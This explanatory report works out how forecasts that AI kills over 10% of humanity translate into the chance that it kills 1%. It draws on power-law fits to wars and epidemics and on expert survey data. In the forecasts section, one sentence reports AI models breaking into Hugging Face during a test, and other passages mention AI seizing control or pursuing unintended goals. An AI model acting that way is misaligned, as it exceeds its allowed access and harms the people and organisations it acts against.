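# Estimating the chance that AI kills 1% of people from forecasts about 10%

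## What a forecast about 10% says about 1%

Researchers who ask experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe usually ask about an event that kills more than 10% of humanity. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put this question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts) and members of the public. The survey defined the catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid, with AI that can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, and a 1% chance if progress is slow.

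If the 5% is right, the chance that AI kills at least 1% of people must be at least 5%, and it is probably higher. How much higher depends on how many medium-sized catastrophes the experts expect for each very large one, which can't be worked out from the 5%.

### The two death tolls

*Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (Chamie, 2026) puts the world population in 2026 at 8.3 billion, so 10% is about 830 million people and 1% is about 83 million. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion, which lowers the 1% figure to 82 million. Population growth makes slightly more difference for forecasts that run to 2050. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which draws on United Nations projections, puts the population above 9 billion by 2037, when 1% would be more than 90 million people.

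For scale, the table includes past disasters. Its last column shows how many of the 8.3 billion people alive now would die if each disaster killed the same share of the population as it did at the time.

| Event | Deaths | Share of world population at the time | Same share today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 122 million | 27.2% | 2.3 billion |
| Plague of Justinian, 541–549 | 39 million | 14.9% | 1.2 billion |
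| Second World War | 70 million | 3.1% | 257 million |
| 1918 influenza | 17.4 to 100 million | 0.95% to 5.4% | 79 to 448 million |
| First World War | 20 million | 1.1% | 91 million |
| COVID-19, 2020–2023 | 22.1 million | 0.28% | 23 million |

The figures for the wars and the two plagues come from Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, which divides each death toll by the world population at the start of the event. The range for the influenza comes from Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020), which collects estimates that differ almost sixfold; Steinhardt's figure is 41 million deaths, or 2.2%. For COVID-19, WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths (deaths above the number predicted from earlier trends), compared with 7.0 million reported deaths. The COVID-19 share in the table assumes a world population of 8 billion, which was reached in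 November 2022 according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025).

A 1% catastrophe would kill about the same share of humanity as the First World War, or three to four times the share that COVID-19 killed. Catastrophes that large have happened more than once in the last 120 years. A 10% catastrophe would kill more than three times the share that the Second World War did, and the last event on Steinhardt's list to kill over 10% of humanity was the Black Death.

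### Exceedance probability and the rescaling factor

The panel's forecast and the one the reader wants are both exceedance probabilities, meaning probabilities that an event kills at least a stated share of people by a stated date. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, writes such quantities as P(X > x), where X is the uncertain size and x the threshold. Earthquake scientists use the same idea. The calculation in the US Geological Survey's guide *Earthquake Hazards 201* starts with the most violent ground motions possible at a site and works downward, adding probabilities until the total reaches a chosen value. Ground motion at the site has that probability of exceeding the level where the adding stops.

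Deaths can be counted downward in the same way. Steinhardt lists 17 wars, famines and epidemics since 230 BC that lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1% of humanity. Of these, five killed at least 2%, two killed at least 10%, and one killed more than 20%. Plotting these counts against the death toll gives a severity curve. For a forecast, the curve shows the exceedance probability at each toll instead of a count of past events. It can never rise as the toll rises, because every event that meets a higher threshold also meets the lower ones.

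The quantity a reader needs in order to get from 10% to 1% is the ratio of two points on this curve. Write p10 for the exceedance probability at a toll of 10% and p1 for the one at 1%. The rescaling factor is

m = p1 / p10

for the same kind of event and the same dates. On Steinhardt's list it would be 17 divided by 2, or 8.5. That is a crude number. Steinhardt thinks it very likely that old records miss events, and chroniclers presumably lost track of a 1% famine more easily than of a plague that killed a quarter of the world, so the true ratio for history may well be higher. Whether history is any guide to AI is another matter.

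One thing about m needs no data. Every event that kills 10% of people also kills 1%, so p1 includes all of p10. What p1 adds is the chance, call it q, that the worst AI event by the date in question kills at least 1% but less than 10%. Then

p1 = p10 + q, and so m = 1 + q / p10.

Since q cannot be negative, m cannot be below 1. With the panel's 5%, p1 is 5% if middling catastrophes add nothing, 10% if they add 5 percentage points (m = 2), and 17% if they add 12 (m = 3.4). A forecaster who gave 5% for the larger toll and 3% for the smaller would have made a mistake. If each panel member's figure for 1% is at least as high as their figure for 10%, the same is true of the panel's medians.

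A forecast about 10% sets no matching upper limit on p1, which could be anything up to 100%. One expert might worry only about AI systems that seize control and kill everybody, while another mostly expects wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse and that usually kill no more than a few percent of humanity. Both might answer 5% to the panel's question about 10%. Asked about 1%, the first would say 5% again, and the second might say 40%.

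A useful ceiling requires more information, such as a forecast for a smaller toll, since the severity curve can't be higher at 1% than at, say, a million deaths. Existing forecasts of this kind give only loose ceilings. The same panel gave a median of 62% for an AI-driven event by 2050 that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Any event that kills 83 million people would count, which suggests that p1 is below 62%. But that is more than twelve times the 5%, so it rules out very little. The two figures also aren't quite comparable, because only the 5% assumes rapid AI progress.

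Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports on a study that seems more relevant here, with a threshold of more than 1 million deaths. Experts gave 21.5% over five years to the risk that AI systems come to possess dangerous capabilities, and at least 10% to 18 of the 24 risks. But an event also counted if it caused more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, so some unknown part of the 21.5% belongs to events in which few people die. The 24 risks also overlap (AI-built weapons could fall under more than one of them), so we can't add their probabilities to get one for AI as a whole, and an upper limit on one risk doesn't limit the total.

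### What the shape of the curve implies

The other option is to assume a shape for the severity curve. The usual assumption for deadly events is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a toll x falls as x to the power of minus α:

P(X ≥ x) = C × x^(−α)

Here C is a constant that sets how common the events are, and α, the tail exponent, sets how fast the chance shrinks as the toll grows. With x in percent of humanity, the rescaling factor follows in three lines:

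p1 = C × 1^(−α) = C

p10 = C × 10^(−α)

m = p1 / p10 = 10^α

The constant cancels. It doesn't matter how common catastrophes are overall, only how steeply the curve falls. A tail exponent of 0.3 makes m about 2, an exponent of 0.53 makes it 3.4, and an exponent of 1 makes it 10. Multiplied straight into the panel's 5%, these would give 10%, 17% and 50%, so a modest disagreement about α becomes a very large one about the answer. (Multiplying straight in overstates the higher figures somewhat, for a reason that comes below.)

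Steinhardt's list of catastrophes gives α = 1, near the top of that range. Events that kill at least 1% of people have occurred about 0.02 times a year since 1500. Steinhardt fits a curve to the whole list in which the rate is inversely proportional to the toll, so the rate at 10% is 0.002 a year. That rate is an extrapolation beyond the modern record, since none of the 11 events since 1500 killed more than 3.1%. Other researchers have fitted wars and pandemics separately and more carefully.

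The reason for using a power law is that it allows one event to be far deadlier than any other of its kind, as often happens. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, give the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest terrorist attack. Taleb reserves the term "fat tails" for power laws and other distributions with extremely thick tails.

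Under a power law, the factor is also the same for every tenfold step. If 1% events are ten times as common as 10% events, then 0.1% events should be ten times as common as 1% events. Steinhardt's data don't fit this pattern, since events that killed at least 0.1% occurred 0.08 times a year, only four times as often as 1% events. The published version of the study, *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, offers two explanations: the records may miss smaller events, or the true curve may be log-normal, meaning the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve.

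If the log-normal explanation is right, the curve has a thinner tail than a power law. It gets steeper as the toll grows, so 10% events are rarer, relative to 1% events, than a power law fitted to smaller disasters would suggest. This makes the factor m larger, and it can be much larger if the tail is very thin. On an exponential curve with an average toll of 3% of humanity, for example, m is about 20. A thin tail lowers the estimate for large events when it is worked out from the frequency of small ones. But if the chance of a large event is fixed at 5%, a thin tail implies that smaller events are very common.

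AI might produce a curve unlike either of these. Some people expect the death tolls of AI catastrophes to be bimodal, with one peak at few or no deaths and another at nearly everyone dead, though others dispute this. A bimodal severity curve drops quickly at small tolls, then stays almost flat from 1% of humanity to 95%, because very few events have tolls in that range, so m is close to 1. If events that kill between 1% and 10% added half a percentage point to the panel's 5%, the chance that AI kills at least 1% would be 5.5%, and the long record of wars and plagues would have almost no bearing on that estimate.

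### Multiplying large probabilities

If p10 is 10% and m is 3.4, multiplying them gives 34%. If p10 is 30%, the same calculation gives 102%, which is impossible, so something must already have been wrong with the calculation that gave 34%.

Multiplying a probability by a ratio of rates overstates the answer. If events that kill 1% of people occur 3.4 times as often as events that kill 10%, the expected number of them is 3.4 times as high. The chance of at least one rises by less than that, because a future with two or more such events counts only once. When probabilities are small, two events in the same period are so unlikely that the difference is negligible. If p10 is 1%, the correct answer is 3.36%, and multiplying gives 3.4%.

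Earthquake scientists deal with this routinely. *Earthquake Rates and Probabilities in the United States* multiplies a yearly rate by a number of years to get the expected number of earthquakes, and only then converts the result into a probability of one or more. The accumulated rate is the hazard. For a probability p it is

h = −ln(1 − p)

and, unlike probabilities, hazards add over time and can be multiplied by m without ever producing a chance above 100%. For p10 = 10% the hazard is −ln(0.90), or about 0.105, a conversion that *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About Return Periods* also works through. Multiply by 3.4 to get 0.358, then turn that back into a probability: 1 − e^(−0.358) is 30%. The whole calculation fits in one formula,

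p1 = 1 − (1 − p10)^m

and here 1 − 0.90^3.4 = 30%, not 34%. Strictly, then, m is a ratio of hazards, and it is a ratio of probabilities only when both are small.

| p10 | m | Straight multiplication | With hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 3.4 | 17% | 16% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 34% | 30% |
| 5% | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 30% | 3.4 | 102% | 70% |

Multiplying Steinhardt's historical annual rates by 25 years closely approximates the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of people, but overstates the chance of one that kills 1%. For the 10% toll, a rate of 0.002 a year adds up to 0.05, which Steinhardt reads as a 5% chance; the exact figure is 4.9%. For the 1% toll, a rate of 0.02 a year adds up to 0.5, but the chance of at least one such event is 39%.

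The formula still assumes that the forecaster knows the rate, which is doubtful with AI. A 5% forecast might come from someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI turns out to be extremely dangerous and a 90% chance that it poses no danger. In the dangerous case, they put the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of people at 50%. With m at 3.4, the chance of a 1% catastrophe in that case is 1 − 0.5^3.4, or about 91%, which makes the overall chance about 9%. Applying the formula directly to the 5% forecast gives 16%. When m is the same in every case, uncertainty about the rate always lowers the answer, so for a given m the formula is best read as an upper estimate.

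## Choosing the 10% forecast and matching its definitions

The panel's 5% assumes rapid AI progress, so it is the wrong input for estimating the overall chance of the catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives the same experts' median forecasts without that assumption, which were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The 2% is probably the best starting point for a calculation that runs to 2050, because it doesn't require guessing how likely rapid progress is.

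Other forecasters have given probabilities from under 1% to 6% for the same year, but they weren't all answering quite the same question. Arithmetic can remove some of the differences, and the rest are real disagreements.

### The available forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, usually called LEAP, includes 339 experts, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Not all of them answer every survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first survey and the eighth, which ran in April and May 2026.

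The ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included the catastrophe questions. Besides the figures for 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' median forecasts were 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if it is rapid.

The panel's superforecasters gave lower forecasts, with medians of 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% when they made no assumption about progress, according to insider.gr's Greek version of a September 2026 Bloomberg article. The article adds that both groups' forecasts roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress, which would put the superforecasters near 2% by 2050.

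The Forecasting Research Institute now collects forecasts from AI models too. On 10 September 2026, it asked four of them for the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people and has AI as its proximate cause. The median forecast was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The institute notes that an AI model had matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July. But the models probably draw on many of the published human forecasts, so their 6% shouldn't count as fully separate evidence.

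An older set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, gives the definition as more than 10% of humans dying within five years. In the tournament, 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts answered that question.

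The last candidate takes some assembly. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, splits the question in two. In early 2025 its users put the chance that the world population falls by at least 10% within five years or less, at some point this century, at 33%. They put the chance that such a catastrophe would result principally from the deployment of AI systems at 40%. Multiplying the two gives

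0.33 × 0.40 = 0.132, or about 13% by 2100.

This number is less certain than it looks. The middle half of users' forecasts ranged from 14% to 52% on the first question and from 15% to 75% on the second, so the product would range from 2% for someone at the bottom of both ranges to 39% for someone at the top of both. The product of the two medians also needn't equal the median of the products, because the people who expect a catastrophe may be the same people who expect AI to cause it.

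The estimate has also changed a lot. Hadshar cites an earlier Metaculus figure of 3.99%, and *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* records 6.16% on 24 September 2023. An up-to-date estimate requires looking up the two current values and multiplying them again.

| Forecast of a 10% AI catastrophe | Collected | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, no assumption | May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
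| LEAP experts, slow progress | May–June 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| LEAP superforecasters, no assumption | May–June 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Four AI models | September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts | June–October 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Metaculus, two questions multiplied | Early 2025 | | | 13% |

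The expert forecast in the table falls from 5% to 2% while the superforecaster forecast stays about the same. The two expert groups contain different people, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that experts became less worried. The 30 AI experts of 2022 had signed up for a months-long tournament about existential risk, and people who do that are presumably more worried than most.

The LEAP survey also closed about six weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test. According to insider.gr, this is part of the reason fears of an AI catastrophe returned to public attention. A new survey might well give higher numbers.

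### Which deaths count, and over how long

LEAP and the XPT both count deaths over five years. Someone who cares about sudden disasters might prefer to count deaths within a single year. The 10% forecast is a lower limit on the chance of a 1% catastrophe either way, because if 10% of people die over five years, at least 2% must die in one of those years.

The window matters much more at 1%, because a disaster can kill 1% of people over five years at a rate of 0.2% a year. The First World War killed 1.1% of the world's population in about four years, an average of less than 0.3% a year. It would count as a 1% event with a five-year window but almost certainly not with a one-year window. The shorter window excludes such events from p1, which lowers the rescaling factor m.

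The historical list that gave m = 8.5 uses a looser rule than either, because it includes events that took up to a decade. It's simplest to keep the forecasters' five years throughout and treat a factor based on longer events as slightly too high.

Ordinary deaths cause a bigger problem. About 0.75% of the world's population, some 62 million people, dies in a normal year, which comes to about 3.7% over five years. If we changed "10%" to "1%" in the panel's wording and counted every death, the world would pass the threshold every 16 months without any catastrophe.

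Even at 10% the literal wording makes some difference. If LEAP's definition includes ordinary deaths, they supply 3.7 of the 10 percentage points, and the catastrophe has to supply only the other 6.3. With a tail exponent of 0.53, the factor for getting from 6.3% down to 1% is

6.3^0.53 = 2.7

and not 3.4. Starting from 2%, the chance of a 1% catastrophe would then be 5.2%, compared with 6.6% if the catastrophe itself must kill the full 10%. Most of the experts were probably thinking of deaths that the catastrophe causes, so 3.4 is the better match for that exponent, but there's no way to be sure that everyone read the question like that.

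Metaculus errs in the opposite direction because it measures the fall in population, and births offset some of the deaths. The world's population is projected to grow from 8.3 billion in 2026 to 9 billion in 2037, or about 3.7% every five years, so a catastrophe spread over five years would have to kill nearly 14% of people to reduce the population by 10%. A fast one would need to kill only a little more than 10%, since Metaculus allows any period up to five years. The same exponent gives a factor of 4 for going from 14% to 1%.

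The solution in both cases is to count only deaths above the number that would have occurred anyway, as WHO did for COVID-19, and to use this count for both the 1% and 10% thresholds. A 1% catastrophe is then one that adds about 83 million deaths over five years to the roughly 310 million expected anyway.

### What counts as caused by AI

The forecasts differ in how directly AI must cause the deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI". The AI models were asked about a "proximate cause", and Metaculus requires that the catastrophe result principally from deploying AI. These phrases fit a case where an AI system kills people while pursuing goals its developers never intended. They fit less well if a terrorist group designs a virus with an AI model's help, and it is unclear whether they cover a nuclear war that began with a faulty AI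 warning system.

The experts disagreed about this. Some wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Insider.gr quotes one participant who thought the most plausible routes to deaths on this scale would involve human decisions, even if AI played a supporting role. That person could believe AI raises the risk considerably and still give a low probability when asked about direct causation.

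A reader who wants to include every catastrophe to which AI contributes can put a limit on the adjustment. Asked about a 10% catastrophe from any cause, the median LEAP expert gave 4.2% by 2050. A catastrophe to which AI contributes can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause, so the broader figure should lie between 2% and 4.2%. These limits are approximate because they are medians from two different questions. The gap is proportionally smaller for rapid progress. The experts gave 10% for AI and 15% for all causes by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

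Someone who cares only about AI systems acting against their developers' intentions has to guess what share of the 2% comes from them. If the guess is half, the input is 1%. It is even less clear what the XPT's AI forecasts cover, because its organizers asked about engineered pathogens separately, and a participant could have counted an AI-designed virus under either AI or pathogens.

The 1% estimate must use the same definition of an AI catastrophe as the 10% forecast. For example, many people would call a war that kills 100 million people an AI catastrophe if AI chose many of the targets. If the forecaster's 2% excludes such wars, p1 must exclude them too. Otherwise, the change in definition will inflate m.

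### Changing the date

The published dates are far apart, and many readers will want a forecast for a date in between, such as 2035. This is easy to calculate from hazards because they add over time. For example, the experts' forecasts for rapid progress are 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. I assume that both dates refer to the end of the year.

Hazard to 2030: −ln(0.99) = 0.0101

Hazard to 2050: −ln(0.95) = 0.0513

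Hazard from 2031 to 2050: 0.0513 − 0.0101 = 0.0412

Five of those twenty years have passed by the end of 2035. If the hazard builds up evenly, these five years contribute a quarter of 0.0412, or 0.0103, and the total is 0.0204. That converts back to a probability of 2.0%.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 (interpolated) | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
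| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 2.0% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2% |
| LEAP superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.88% |

The assumption that the hazard builds up evenly fits the experts' figures well for rapid progress, but less well for slow progress. Their rapid-progress figures imply a hazard of about 0.22% a year until 2030 and 0.21% a year from then until 2050. For slow progress, the yearly hazard more than doubles after 2030, from 0.02% to 0.05%. It may still be rising in 2035, in which case the slow-progress figure of 0.3% for that year is too high. If the accumulated hazard instead grew by the same percentage every year, the 2035 figures would be 0.15% for slow progress and 1.5% for rapid progress.

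Converting forecasts to the same end date can also explain part of their apparent disagreement. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) contrasts the XPT superforecasters' 2.1% with the 30.5% chance that nine expert forecasters gave in 2023 of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200. The second forecast covers an extra century. Assuming a constant annual risk from 2023, it becomes about 15% by 2100.

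That is still seven times the superforecasters' number. It also refers to a higher death toll, so those nine forecasters' figure for a 10% catastrophe must be at least as high. About half of the original fourteenfold gap came from the difference in dates, and the rest is disagreement between the two groups.

### Slow progress, rapid progress and the weights

The forecasts that depend on a scenario are useful to readers who have their own view of AI progress. Such a reader can weight the two forecasts and add them up. With a 50% chance of rapid progress and a 50% chance of slow progress, the chance of a 10% catastrophe by 2050 is

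0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%

and with a 10% chance of rapid progress it is 1.4%. The scenarios are alternatives, so it is right to average probabilities here and not hazards.

It is less clear where the weights should come from. In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, LEAP described three scenarios for the end of 2030. Even in the slow one, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in weeks. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute at first presented these numbers as probabilities.

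Critics pointed out that the experts hadn't given probabilities. The question asked them to forecast a vote share, the percentage of the panel that would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. For example, someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win.

Suppose one expert sees a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that the whole panel would call it rapid progress, and otherwise expects no votes for that scenario. This expert's average forecast for the vote share is 23%. A second expert is sure that 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will see it as rapid progress. This expert also answers 23%, but sees almost no chance that most of the panel will agree that progress was rapid. An expert who sees a 51% chance of the obvious breakthrough might report the most likely vote share, which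 is 100%, rather than the average.

One of the survey's authors defended the format by saying that there is no objective test for which scenario came true, so asking people to predict the panel's later verdict gives the institute something to score them against. But the institute changed its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. So the 23% is at best the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will call the progress rapid, but only if the experts reported averages.

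The forecasts with no assumption offer a check that avoids the vote shares. If the 2% by 2050 were a mixture of the 1% for slow progress and the 5% for rapid progress, with r as the weight on rapid progress, then

2% = (1 − r) × 1% + r × 5%, and so r = 25%.

The forecasts for 2030 give 24% and those for 2100 give 37.5%. The first two are close to the disputed 23%, but this may be partly luck. Medians don't generally combine this way, and the calculation has no moderate scenario. Adding one with the original weights of 28%, 49% and 23% would require a forecast of about 1.2% for moderate progress, hardly more than for slow progress. That's possible, but it would mean the experts see most of the danger in a scenario that they give less than a quarter of the weight.

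Other answers from the same panel suggest that even 23% is too high. In the eighth survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at up to five times the cost of human labor. If it happens, the experts saw a 25% chance of it by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039. The rapid scenario should be less likely than that, because it also includes physical tasks and has to arrive by 2030. The comparison isn't exact, because a scenario can be the best match without every detail coming true.

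None of this affects the 2%, which is the main reason to prefer it. Rescaling before or after averaging also makes little difference. With m at 3.4 and a 25% weight on rapid progress, rescaling each scenario first gives 6.5%, and rescaling the 2% gives 6.6%.

### How much to trust the inputs

We can partly test these forecasters because 38 of the XPT's 172 questions have resolved. They did badly on AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across that and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

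If faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely, as the LEAP panel believes, then people who underestimated progress in 2022 probably underestimated the risk as well. The tournament's follow-up survey gives a rough idea of how much. Hadshar reports that superforecasters raised their estimate of human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070. But LEAP's superforecasters, answering after years of surprising progress, gave 0.88% for a 10% catastrophe by 2050, barely above the 0.73% given in 2022. Only their figure for 2030 is much higher, 0.1% compared with 0.01%. Either the surprise mostly changed superforecasters' views about the near future, or the two groups differ in some other way.

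The test doesn't help much with choosing between experts and superforecasters. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between a person's accuracy and their view of long-term risks. It did find that medians were much more accurate than individuals. That is a reason to use a panel's median rather than the most famous expert's opinion, although the evidence comes from questions about the near future.

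The tournament's organizers couldn't wait for outcomes after 2030, so for those dates they rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower risks. Among the AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 0.5% by 2050, a tenth of the full group's median, but that was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar suggests this could be because they belong to a small community whose members had already discussed these forecasts.

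Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percent, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. LEAP is running its own tests of such effects. Until those results are out, there is no reason to rely on the second decimal place in 0.88%.

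Narayanan and Kapoor make a more fundamental objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, who form a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction by AI has no reference class, and that nobody has a theory from which to deduce its probability. They contrast this with asteroids, where astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones because the process is physical. Forecasters can therefore only guess about AI, and a good record of forecasting elections doesn't make their guesses reliable.

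They add that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything with one who is just as good but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of having the better logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy. They also suspect that actual forecasts are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or take up forecasting.

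Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, similarly says in the Irish Times that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", though she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

Narayanan and Kapoor also report the forecasters' reply. Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, argues that nearly every event looks unique until someone finds the right comparison. A Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but it could still be compared with other failed negotiations and with other countries' withdrawals from treaties. The XPT's organizers argue more modestly that people will keep debating these risks anyway, so it is better to record their beliefs as numbers and let others see how they change.

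Both sides have a point, but the 100 million forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem, because they concern the difference between forecasts of 1% and even smaller true probabilities. The difference between 2% and 0.2% is much easier to detect. Among 300 independent events, about six should happen if forecasts of 2% are right, and most likely one or none if the true probability is 0.2%. But nobody has 300 events that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the missing reference class is still a problem.

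Narayanan and Kapoor's objection seems to be right about the 10% forecast, at least where the forecast depends on humans losing control of AI. A reader should therefore treat the 2% as the middle of a wide range, with the superforecasters' 0.88% and the AI models' 6% as reasonable alternatives, and not be surprised if the truth lies outside that range. The objection is weaker for parts of the rescaling factor. If AI kills tens of millions of people through a war or a pandemic, we can compare that with past wars and pandemics, and researchers have measured how quickly those become rarer as the death toll rises.

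## Scaling with distributions fitted to wars and pandemics

Most power laws fitted to the death tolls of wars, epidemics and natural disasters have tail exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. With these exponents, catastrophes that kill at least 1% of people are roughly 3 to 5 times as common as those that kill at least 10%. Applying a factor of 3 to the LEAP experts' 2% chance that AI kills at least 10% of people by 2050 gives a 5.9% chance that it kills at least 1%, and a factor of 5 gives 9.6%.

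The method takes only the slope of the severity curve from history, so it doesn't require AI catastrophes to be as frequent as wars. Some people dispute its assumption that AI catastrophes become rarer with size at about the same rate as wars and pandemics.

### Density exponents and tail exponents

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, fits a power law to the battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The exponent is chosen by maximum likelihood, meaning it is the one that makes the recorded tolls most probable. Small wars don't follow the power law, so Clauset also estimates the toll at which it begins. That estimate is 7,061 battle deaths, which leaves 51 wars and gives an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07. A statistical test could not distinguish the 51 tolls from random draws from the fitted curve.

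The 1.53 is a density exponent. It describes how common wars of about a given size are, whereas a forecast asks about wars of at least a given size. To get from one to the other, we add up the density from x upward:

P(X ≥ x) ∝ ∫ₓ^∞ t^(−1.53) dt = x^(−0.53) / 0.53

The integration lowers the exponent by one, so the tail exponent is 0.53 and m is 10^0.53, or 3.4. Moving the exponent up or down by one standard error gives a range for m of 2.9 to 4.0.

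It is easy to use an exponent of 1.53 by mistake instead of 0.53. The multiplier is then 10^1.53 = 34, which is ten times too high, and the experts' 2% forecast becomes a 50% chance of a catastrophe that kills 1% of people, instead of 6.6%.

This mistake is easy to make because notation varies. Clauset writes α for the density exponent, while other researchers write α for the tail exponent. Others report a shape parameter, ξ, which is 1 divided by the tail exponent. A reported value of 1.5 therefore corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.5 if it is a density exponent, or 0.67 if it is ξ.

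### The fitted exponents

*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) also used maximum likelihood to fit power laws to several databases. The density exponents ranged from 1.54 to 1.64 for conflicts and from 1.48 to 1.81 for disasters.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, went back much further. They collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that killed more than 3,000 people, counting civilians as well as soldiers. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, which is a power law with an extra scale parameter, σ, that lets the curve bend at small tolls before it straightens out. The chance that a toll exceeds the chosen threshold by more than w is

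(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

For large w, this falls as w to the power of −1/ξ, so 1/ξ is the tail exponent. This form is a natural choice because a theorem in extreme value theory shows that the largest values from a wide class of distributions approximately follow it.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020) repeated their analysis for disease in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, using 72 epidemics between 429 BC and 2020 that each killed more than 1,000 people. The fit uses only the 25 epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, so the standard error is large.

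*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) found a tail exponent of 0.71 for the intensity of epidemics since 1600. Intensity is deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's duration, so the exponent describes deaths per year, not the total over five years.

The table converts all of these to m. The ranges move each exponent by its reported error in both directions.

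| Data | Period | Events | Fitted above | Reported exponent | Tail exponent | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states | 1823–2003 | 95 | 7,061 deaths | density 1.53 ± 0.07 | 0.53 | 3.4 (2.9–4.0) |
| Wars of all kinds | 1816–2007 | 662 | 3,000 | density 1.63 ± 0.03 | 0.63 | 4.3 (4.0–4.6) |
| Conflicts | 1946–2008 | 1,957 | 1,000 | density 1.54 ± 0.06 | 0.54 | 3.5 (3.0–4.0) |
| Battle-related deaths | 1989–2014 | 1,306 | 1,000 | density 1.64 ± 0.07 | 0.64 | 4.4 (3.7–5.1) |
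| Violent conflicts, deaths | AD 1–2015 | 565 | 25,000 | ξ 1.50 ± 0.12 | 0.67 | 4.6 (4.1–5.3) |
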